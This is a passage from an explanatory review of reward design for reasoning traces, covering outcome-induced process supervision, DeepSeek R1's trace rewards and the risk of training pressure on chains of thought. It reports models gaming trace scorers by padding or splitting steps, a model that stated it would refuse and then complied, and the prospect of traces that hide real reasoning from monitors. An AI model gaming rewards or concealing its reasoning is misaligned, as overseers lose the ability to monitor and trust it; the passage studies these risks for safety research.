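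Rewards for final answers can also teach a judge to track individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes its thoughts before predicting whether a solution succeeded. It proves that, under two conditions, the model can predict accurately only if its thoughts contain information about the steps. The solution's surface features must not reveal the outcome, and the outcome must depend closely on whether the steps are correct. The second condition fails when generators often correct their mistakes.

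### What developers have disclosed

When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the intended language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The traces became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. For general questions, a helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

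Research papers reveal less about commercial models. VPPO came from Tencent's AI laboratory in 2026, but the experiments used small Qwen models and don't show how Tencent trains its own products. Yao and colleagues' 2026 experiment with early rewards for coding agents used a 9-billion-parameter model. These results show what a method can do at small scale, but they don't show which rewards were used to train the leading models of 2026.

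### Training pressure on the trace

Rewarding the trace can teach the generator to write reasoning that the scorer accepts instead of reasoning better. The generators in this section gained reward by adding preliminaries, splitting steps or writing nothing. These tricks are easy to notice because the text looks odd or the answers get worse.

A more serious failure would be a trace that reads well but hides how the model reached its answer. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that it should refuse a harmful request and then complied. If developers penalise traces that discuss complying, a model can avoid the penalty by refusing, or by complying without discussing it. A scorer that sees only the trace would reward both equally. The safety score would then improve, but people who monitor the model's reasoning would lose a warning sign.

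The failures reported here make this risk credible but do not demonstrate it, because they show generators exploiting scorers, not concealing their reasons. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced performance, which shows only that rewarding the form of a trace can interfere with solving problems.

Process rewards do not always make reasoning worse. In a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning traces stayed about the same after reinforcement learning with a process reward model. This result is informative because human annotators checked the traces, and their verdicts were not used as the reward. To detect whether a model is concealing its real reasoning, researchers would also have to test whether the written reasons influenced the answer, for example by changing a reason and seeing whether the answer changes.
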